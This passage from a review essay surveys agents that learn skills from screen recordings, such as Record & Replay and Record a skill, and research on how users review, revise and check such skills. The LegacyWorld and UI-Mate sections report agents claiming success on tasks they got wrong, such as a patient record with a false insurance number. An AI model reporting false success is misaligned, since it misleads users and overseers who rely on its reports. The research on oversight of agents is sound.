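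The analysis of the grid experiment covered 45 people, who ranked features by importance and drew the best path they could find. The more distorted the map, the worse they did on both tasks, with correlations between −0.63 and −0.97. Workload was higher with more complex maps when the rewards were random (a correlation of 0.53), but the correlation was not significant when neighbouring squares had similar rewards (0.23). In a second experiment, which used colours instead of locations, distortion still predicted how well people ranked features but not how well they chose a path. Sanneman and colleagues note that the colour maps were more complicated to look at.

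An office agent summarising what it learned faces the same choice. It could describe its behaviour separately for rides under and over 50 dollars, or for City Cabs and other firms. The two summaries are equally short, but only one helps the user predict when the agent will ask for approval. In this experiment, as in the self-driving car experiment, the researchers had chosen the reward functions, and participants did not have to decide whether the functions matched what they wanted.

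### Revising a skill without breaking it

When users correct complex behaviour, they also have to check that the correction has not broken something else. Developers of skill files often face this problem. One of the five developers whom Yan, Lian and colleagues (2026) interviewed for *SkillLens* described fixing the rule that determines which skill an agent uses. After fixing one failed case, the developer has to check that the cases that used to work still do.

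Spot checks can easily miss cases that a revision breaks. If a revision breaks two of 100 test cases, a random check of ten has a 19% chance of including at least one of them. Comparing all 100 results before and after the revision would show both.

SkillLens makes this comparison across versions of a skill. It plots performance for each version and lists which cases went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The developer can select a group of these and see which skills the agent used, what changed in their text, and what the agent did at each step. A language model suggests explanations and revisions, which the developer can edit or reject. The developer can test a revision on some or all of the cases, or run it several times to see whether an improvement was just luck.

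Yan and colleagues gave 20 people with relevant experience the same eight versions of a set of web-search skills and their results on 100 questions. Half used SkillLens, and half used tables, raw records and a chat assistant. They had 40 minutes to choose a change in performance to investigate, revise a skill, run it and decide whether to keep the revision.

| Measure | SkillLens | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
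| Completed the task | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Median time, if completed | 26 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Top score for quality of evidence | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Mental demand, out of 7 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Usability, out of 100 | 70 | 47 |
| High confidence that the evidence supported their explanation | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

SkillLens made the work easier, and its users checked more widely, looking at whether other cases had improved or got worse before they kept a revision. Several people in the baseline group kept a revision because it fixed the case they had started with, or a few similar ones, while a larger pattern of errors remained.

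The study does not show that the wider checks led to better skills, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge. The groups differed much less in the quality of their evidence than in their confidence in it. This could mean that SkillLens made people too confident, or that the baseline group had better evidence than they realised. With ten people in each group, it is hard to tell. The skills in the study already existed as text, and no participant had taught them by demonstration. A skill file that an agent writes from a recording would need the same kind of maintenance, but its user may not have 100 test cases with known answers.

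### Stopping at every step

In long sequences, later steps can also hide earlier errors. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) presents PISTA, an Excel agent that pauses so that users can check its work as it goes. PISTA works from typed requests rather than demonstrations.

In a preliminary study with eight people, very small steps disrupted the work, while large ones were hard to check. PISTA therefore pauses only when it changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps. If one formula fills 500 cells, PISTA shows the formula, the data it uses and an explanation, so the user doesn't have to inspect each cell. The user can ask a question or correct only that step. When a correction affects later steps, PISTA redoes them in a separate branch and keeps the original for comparison.

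Sixteen people each did one task with PISTA and one with a version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them. Each task had five parts, such as calculating prices from a second sheet or removing duplicates.

| Measure | PISTA | All at once |
|---|---|---|
| Share of task parts completed correctly | 53% | 50% |
| Problems detected per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Points in participants' explanations of what the agent did | 4.38 | 2.94 |
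| Words per prompt | 13 | 28 |

People understood the agent's work better with PISTA, and their explanations were significantly richer. They also wrote shorter prompts, because they could correct one step without describing the whole task again. But with either version, roughly half of the task was still wrong or unfinished.

The difference in the number of problems detected is small, and Sabouri and colleagues do not report it as significant. The count includes problems that the software pointed out, and it doesn't measure what share of all problems participants caught, because the agent could make different mistakes in each session. Some participants said they would have missed a particular error without the pauses, which is believable but hard to verify. Only six of the 16 participants used the feature that displays formulas.

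Pauses would work similarly for an agent that learned from a demonstration. But like other previews, they cover only the data the agent is processing, so the user would learn nothing about the approval limit on a day without a receipt above 50 dollars.

*Distill* (2026) describes a system whose input is closer to a demonstration. The system infers what a user wants a robot to do from a sequence of actions the user gives it. It removes the actions that do not seem essential, about half on average, and lets the user check the rest before it makes a plan. In two studies, the users' changes made no significant difference to the length of the sequence or the plan. In the study with set tasks, they also made no difference to whether the plan achieved the goal. One user restored a removed action, which lengthened the plan from eight steps to ten.

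Users in these studies mostly confirmed what the software proposed. They may have had little to correct, or they may have overlooked mistakes. Comparing plans before and after the check cannot show which explanation is right, but an experiment with deliberately planted errors could.

### Whether explanations help people find errors

An explanation can help the user check a rule, or merely make the rule sound right. An experiment can distinguish these effects only if it includes wrong rules and measures both accuracy and confidence. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) did this in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*.

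An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result, much like a constraint in an inferred rule. The researchers showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an assertion that a language model had written, and asked whether the assertion was correct. Half of the assertions were wrong. For example, one function returned the items two lists have in common, without duplicates. Its wrong assertion looked plausible but failed if the first list contained a shared item twice.

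The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the wrong ones, and their confidence was roughly 4 out of 5 in both cases. If people reviewed 100 of an agent's rules with the same accuracy, and ten of the rules were wrong, they would approve about 67 of the 90 correct rules and five of the ten wrong ones. About 7% of the approved rules would then be wrong, compared with 10% before the review.

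Some of the assertions came with a comment in plain English. Overall, the comments did not make people more accurate. Poor comments, which left out a condition, added one or did both, led to less accurate judgements than exact comments did. Poor comments also raised average confidence to 4.25 out of 5, from 3.99 without a comment. In a separate session, ten programmers who thought aloud as they worked often compared each part of the assertion with the function's description. This helps explain why people can accept an assertion that resembles the description but contains a logical error.

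These programmers were checking code against a description, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the assertions. Current models make fewer such mistakes and probably write better comments. Their explanations are therefore more trustworthy, but the remaining errors are no easier to see, and people who rarely find an error may stop looking.

The PISTA study points to the same risk. Participants trusted PISTA more than the version that worked all at once, and one said this made them feel less need to check thoroughly. Sabouri and colleagues see the added trust as well founded, because people had watched and approved each step. But the results were hardly more accurate, so at least some of the added trust came from taking part in the work.

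Explanations seem most likely to help when they make errors easier to find. Sabouri and colleagues cite research by Vasconcelos and others, which found that explanations reduce overreliance if they make checking easier, and that people tend to accept the AI's answer when checking doesn't seem worth the effort. As with when-then rules, an explicit threshold is easier to check than a word such as "small".

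Software can also make people think before they accept its answer. In an experiment by Buçinca and others, this reduced overreliance, but participants preferred the less demanding versions, even though they had performed worse with them.

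## What is known from products in use

Programming by example reached office workers in 2013, when Microsoft added FlashFill to Excel. The user types the result they want for a row or two, and Excel proposes values for the rest of the column without showing the rule behind them. Suppose a user turns "Ana Ruiz" into "Ruiz". Excel may have learned to take the second word or the last word, and the user can't tell which until they reach a name such as "Ana Ruiz Soto", perhaps hundreds of rows down.

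Mayer and colleagues, who built FlashProg, report that an Excel expert warned that users might not notice such wrong results. Microsoft later gave PowerShell, its scripting tool, a command that extracts data from text by example. The command could display the program it had learned, but an expert complained that the program was unreadable. Mayer and colleagues tried to solve these two problems with FlashProg's English descriptions and its questions.

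Newer products learn from screen recordings and write what they infer in ordinary language so users can read it, but much less is known about whether users actually read it.

### From a recording to a saved skill

OpenAI launched Record & Replay on 18 June 2026 (*ChatGPT Business* release notes, 2026). It was a feature of Codex, OpenAI's agent app, on Mac computers. Anthropic launched Record a skill on 21 July (Sood, *Forget prompts*, 2026). It runs in Cowork, the part of the Claude app for longer tasks, and also requires a Mac. The table draws on OpenAI's guide, *Record & Replay*, and Anthropic's, *How to create custom skills*.

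| Stage | Record & Replay | Record a skill |
|---|---|---|
| Before recording | The user edits a suggested prompt and can add context | The user can start at once |
| Recording | Actions and window content, until the user stops | Screen, clicks, typing and optional speech, for about ten minutes |
| Draft | When to use the skill, what inputs it needs, the steps, and how to verify the result | A new skill, or changes to an existing one |
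| Decision | The user can ask Codex to refine the draft | The user saves or dismisses the proposal |
| Reuse | The user starts a new thread and supplies the values that differ | Claude loads the skill when its description fits the request |

Both companies let users supply information that the recorded actions don't show. OpenAI recommends that, before recording, users state the goal and which inputs may vary. Afterwards, it recommends adding "hidden preferences" to the skill, such as naming conventions, default values and decision points. Anthropic suggests that users talk while recording, for example to explain why they skip a step or how they choose between two options. A user might say, "I'm leaving this box empty because the ride cost less than 50 dollars."

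People don't always narrate their recordings well. In a reply to OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing Record & Replay*, one user observed that the audio is often just "I click here and then there", which is hard for both people and AI to follow. The advice about hidden preferences works only if users remember their own exceptions, and when they review the draft they may forget the same preferences they forgot to mention while recording.

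### Reviewing the draft

The launch post calls the result an "inspectable, editable skill". This is an improvement on FlashFill and Sheepdog, whose rules users could not read. But users can accept a skill without inspecting it. Anthropic presents the proposed skill on a card with "Save" and "Dismiss" buttons, and users have to expand a section called "Content" to read it.

If the recording overlaps with a skill the user already has, Claude may propose changes to that skill instead. The card names the existing skill, and the buttons become "Update" and "Dismiss". This can prevent near-duplicates, but the change may also break the old skill. For example, a user who records how to file a client's taxi ride could change how Claude files every taxi ride. Anthropic's guide does not describe testing the updated skill on earlier cases, the kind of comparison SkillLens provided.

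To check the draft against the recording, the user can open a set of screenshots from the task in which Claude wrote the skill. Anthropic does not keep the video or audio, and deleting the task also deletes the screenshots. If the user said aloud why the approval box was empty, that explanation remains only if Claude wrote it into the skill, because the screenshots show the empty box but not the reason for it. OpenAI's guide does not describe what evidence users can consult after Codex has written the draft.

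The description of when to use a skill is especially worth checking, because an overly broad one can lead the agent to apply correct steps to the wrong task, even if the user never asked for the skill. Claude reads this description, which can be up to 200 characters long, to decide whether to load the rest of the skill. ChatGPT can also use installed skills automatically, according to OpenAI's *Skills in ChatGPT*. OpenAI tells users to review a draft skill, refine it if necessary and then install it, whether or not they recorded it.

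Anthropic advises users to try several prompts that should trigger the skill and to revise the description if Claude doesn't use the skill. These tests don't reveal a description that is too broad. For that, users would also need to try prompts that should not trigger the skill, such as a request to file a hotel bill.

### Changes since launch

The products around these features have changed more than the documented review process has. On 9 July, OpenAI merged Codex into a new ChatGPT desktop app (*ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). The recording feature now also works in ChatGPT Work, the app's agent for longer tasks, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT can learn your repetitive tasks by watching you*. In September, Anthropic began making Cowork's abilities available from any conversation, and users' existing skills carried over. This gives a recorded skill more opportunities to load, so a broad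 description may matter more than it did at launch.

Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list no change to Record a skill up to 12 November, and OpenAI's notes list none to Record & Replay between 25 June and 30 October. However, Anthropic's notes also omit the July launch of Record a skill, and OpenAI's omit the addition of Record & Replay to ChatGPT Work, so smaller changes to the review process could easily be missing too.

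In August, Anthropic added an optional scan for Enterprise customers that checks third-party skills for malicious content. A skill that files an 85-dollar ride without approval isn't malicious, so this kind of scan doesn't replace checking what the agent inferred.

### An expense skill with a wrong generalisation

Suppose a user records an expense claim for the 40-dollar taxi ride, leaves "Send for approval" unchecked, and doesn't mention the 50-dollar limit. The skill file below is an illustration, not the output of either product.

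```
name: File travel expense
description: Files a travel expense from a receipt. Use when
the user asks to submit or file travel costs.

Inputs
- The receipt

The first steps are to open the expense form, attach the receipt and select "Travel" as the category. The remaining steps are to name the claim with the date and amount, for example "2026-12-01 40.00", leave "Send for approval" unchecked, and submit the claim.

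Check
- The claim appears under "Travel" with the correct amount.
```

The file is clear, and every step matches the recording. The agent generalised sensibly in some places, asking for a new receipt and treating the date and amount as values that change. But Step 4 wrongly turns a decision about one small claim into an instruction for all claims. The description is also too broad, since the user demonstrated only a taxi ride and hotels may need different treatment.

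The check at the end will not catch the error, because the agent derived the check from the same recording as the steps. It tests the category and the amount but not the approval, so an 85-dollar claim would pass without approval.

| Review step | What the user sees | Could it reveal the error in step 4? |
|---|---|---|
| Save without opening the text | The proposal card | No |
| Read the steps | An instruction with no condition | Yes, if the user thinks of a larger claim |
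| Look at the screenshots | An empty box beside 40 dollars | Unlikely, because the screenshot agrees with step 4 |
| Add hidden preferences | A draft that lacks the approval limit | Yes, if the user remembers the limit |
| Replay with a 30-dollar receipt | A correct claim | No |
| Replay with an 85-dollar receipt and stop before step 5 | An empty box on a claim that needs approval | Yes, if the user looks at the box |

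The screenshots and the 30-dollar replay could give the user more confidence in a faulty skill. The screenshots can show whether the agent misread what happened, such as when a draft names the wrong menu, but not whether it was right to generalize from it.

The 85-dollar replay is the most reliable of these steps because the user can see the mistake on the screen, but it depends on the user choosing that receipt. Tom's Guide's reviewer, who tried Record & Replay, prefers to keep the first few replays small when organising files, because a misplaced file is harder to correct than a wrong entry in a form. Small replays limit the damage, but they also give the user less evidence of mistakes. If one claim in ten is above 50 dollars, three randomly chosen claims have only a 27% chance of including one.

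The same article's prompt for recording an expense report has the agent ask the user to check the amount, category and attached receipt before submitting. These checks are sensible, but none covers the approval box. A user who follows the prompt could confirm all three items on the 85-dollar claim and still submit it without approval.

Once the user has found the error, the repair is short:

```
4. If the amount is above 50 dollars, check "Send for approval".
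   Otherwise, leave it unchecked. If the amount is unclear or in
   another currency, ask before submitting.
```

The user should also narrow the description to taxi rides and add the approval status to the final check. A second replay with the 85-dollar receipt would then test whether the agent follows the new step.

### Skills on altered tasks

Researchers have tested whether several agents that learn from recordings can complete tasks. The results help show how good an unreviewed draft is likely to be.

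*Work2Skill* provides the clearest test of reuse. The researchers collected 350 demonstrations, about eight and a half hours in total, and kept only complete and successful ones. They compared agents with and without the skills that a model wrote from these recordings. They also made altered versions of 64 of the demonstrated tasks, which involve everyday personal and office software. For example, they changed the destination, date and seat preference for a flight. Each agent used skills it had written from the original recordings.

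| Agent | Original tasks solved without a skill | Original tasks solved with a skill | Altered tasks solved without a skill | Altered tasks solved with a skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 31 | 24 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27 | 32 | 29 | 35 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 6 | 13 | 8 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

All the counts are out of 64. With skills, the agents solved about as many altered tasks as original ones, so the skills must have captured more than a fixed series of clicks. GPT-5.5 gained less on the altered tasks mainly because it did better on them without a skill. Even the best agent did not fully complete 29 of the altered tasks.

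These alterations are easier to handle than the approval limit in one respect, because the researchers rewrote the instructions for each altered task, so the agent could read about the new destination or date. The office user just asks the agent to file an 85-dollar receipt, without mentioning that the amount now matters.

The quality of the draft also depends on what the recorder captures and which model writes the skill. GPT-5.5 solved 9 to 14 fewer of the original tasks when the recordings lacked screenshots, keyboard logs or the labels of on-screen controls. It solved 25 tasks instead of 31 when the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B wrote the skills.

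If a recording leaves something uncertain, *Work2Skill* instructs the model writing the skill to add a condition that the agent can check on the screen or to state the limitation in the skill. This could help reviewers, since a user who read "The recording does not show when approval is required" would know exactly what to add. But it works only if the model recognises the uncertainty, and the researchers did not have users review the skills.

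### Readable traces and revisable workflows

*ShowUI-Aloha* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows a reader more of the agent's interpretation. The system first merges the raw recording into meaningful actions, for example by turning separate key presses into one typed word. It then marks each click on a screenshot with a red cross. For each action, a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, uses the marked screenshots to write down what is on the screen, what the user probably intends, what they did and what should happen next.

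In one example, the user types "GITHUB" into a search bar, and the model writes that they want to find and possibly open the program GitHub Desktop. If the user wanted a folder with that name, they could spot the mistake in the stated intention, even though the recorded action is correct. The format is less useful for the empty approval box, because the model writes entries only for actions.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 361 computer tasks and report that it completed more of them than the agents they compared it with. The benefit may depend on the agent that uses the trace. *Work2Skill* reports that with adapted traces from successful demonstrations, GPT-5.5 solved 24 of the 64 original tasks, up from 15, but Claude Opus 4.8 solved 22, down from 27.

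UI-Mate, Tencent's agent, stores the user's edits to a drafted workflow separately from the model's text so that neither overwrites the other. DocWizards also protected manual edits. During a run, UI-Mate gives the live screen priority over the workflow, so it can skip or change a step that does not fit. This makes it more flexible, but users cannot tell exactly what it will do by reading the workflow.

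*UI-Mate* reports that a demonstration raised its agent's rate of complete success on 33 long office tasks from 17.2% to 35.4%. Each demonstration showed the same task that the agent was tested on. A stronger agent had performed most of the demonstrations, and human annotators had completed missing parts and removed detours. The result shows how much a polished demonstration can help an agent repeat a task, but gives little evidence of how the agent would generalise from an office worker's own recording.

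On another 30 tasks, UI-Mate did better with a demonstration on 18 and worse on four. The researchers suggest that the agent may have misapplied the demonstrated procedure or followed it when it conflicted with the screen. They also have 45 human recordings of tasks related but not identical to the test tasks, which would test generalisation better, but so far they have tried only ten in a pilot. Those demonstrations helped overall once the researchers repeated the demonstrated segment for each item in the new task, but the results were too unstable to report as a main finding.

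One UI-Mate example shows why a finished result can mislead a reviewer. The task was to set which bullet a game character fires. Without a demonstration, the agent chose the right bullet but attached it to one copy of the character instead of the template for all copies. The agent treated the task as complete, and a user who glanced at the result might also have missed the error because the two operations look almost the same on the screen.

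### When the agent wrongly reports success

*LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of false success directly. It tested six agents on 28 Windows workflows, such as adding a patient to a dental practice's records or setting up a payroll. Outside experts had confirmed that 18 of the workflows resembled real work. After each run, software checked whether the agent had made the right changes and no others.

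The agents worked from two sets of instructions. People had written one set, with help from experts in the relevant software. For the other, Gemini 3.1 Pro watched one expert recording of each workflow and wrote the steps, which nobody edited. Each agent ran each workflow once with each set. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Agent | Expert-written: correct | Expert-written: false success | From recording: correct | From recording: false success |
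|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | 3 | 14 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 4 | 15 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 4 | 13 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 78 | 19 | 53 | 19 |

In the remaining runs, the agents did not report success. Most of these runs left the records as they were.

Reintjes and colleagues point out that instructions from recordings mostly led to more harmless failures, not more damage, which is reassuring for whoever maintains the records. But a user who sees only the agent's report has slightly less reason to trust a reported success when the instructions come from recordings. With expert-written instructions, 19 of the 97 reported successes were false (about 20%), compared with 19 of 72 (about 26%) with instructions from recordings. The number of false successes was the same,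 but there were fewer real ones.

In one false success, an agent added a patient and returned a plausible record, but the database contained the insurance number 4212505 instead of 1234567890. Someone who only checked that the new patient appeared in the system would have missed the wrong number.

The comparison probably makes recordings look worse than they would be in current products. The recordings contained video with highlighted clicks but no log of what the expert typed, whereas Record a skill captures typing and can capture speech. The agents are also several versions old. Each workflow was run only once, so small differences could be due to chance. In other respects the test was easier than real use. The researchers supplied the goal, the inputs and the definition of a correct result, so the model had to infer only the steps and not, for example, when a claim needs approval.

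A user might have corrected many of the faulty instructions before an agent ran them. Reintjes and colleagues excluded such editing to see what the recordings could provide on their own. Their results therefore give an idea of how many faults the instructions contain, but not how many a reviewer would catch.

### Missing evidence from actual use

OpenAI's and Anthropic's guides and release notes give no figures for how often users open a drafted skill before saving it, how often they edit or reject it, or how many saved skills later turn out to be wrong. The four research papers do not report this either. The Tom's Guide article is an enthusiastic account of one reviewer's experience and does not count the errors in the drafts.

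The makers' documents and the press articles also describe no incident in which a recorded skill did harm. This is weak evidence that such incidents are rare, because a skill that skips approval finishes without an error message, and whoever eventually finds the claim may blame the employee who submitted it. Lau mentioned unnoticed CoScripter errors but also gave no count.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that more than 70% of people using its health feature let ChatGPT use their connected data without asking for permission each time. This suggests that many people will give up repeated confirmations when a product lets them. However, these users were granting access to data, which is related to but different from accepting a rule that an agent has inferred from their behaviour. People might be more careful with a skill that submits expense claims, or less careful because they taught it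 themselves.

Companies that use these products may already be able to get some of the missing data. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* describes logs that record which skills an agent used, which files it read or changed, and whether each action was approved manually or automatically. An employer could use these logs to see whether staff stop approving a skill's actions by hand after the first few runs.

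A company could not tell from these logs whether anyone checked the rule. When a user manually approves an action, the log records the same click however carefully the user reviewed it. To measure checking, the company would also need to know whether the user expanded the draft, what they changed, which cases they tried, and whether the skill later handled other cases correctly. Someone has to decide what the correct result was in those later cases. The employer's approval records could establish this for an expense claim, but only the user can decide it for their own filing habits, and they may not notice that a decision is needed.
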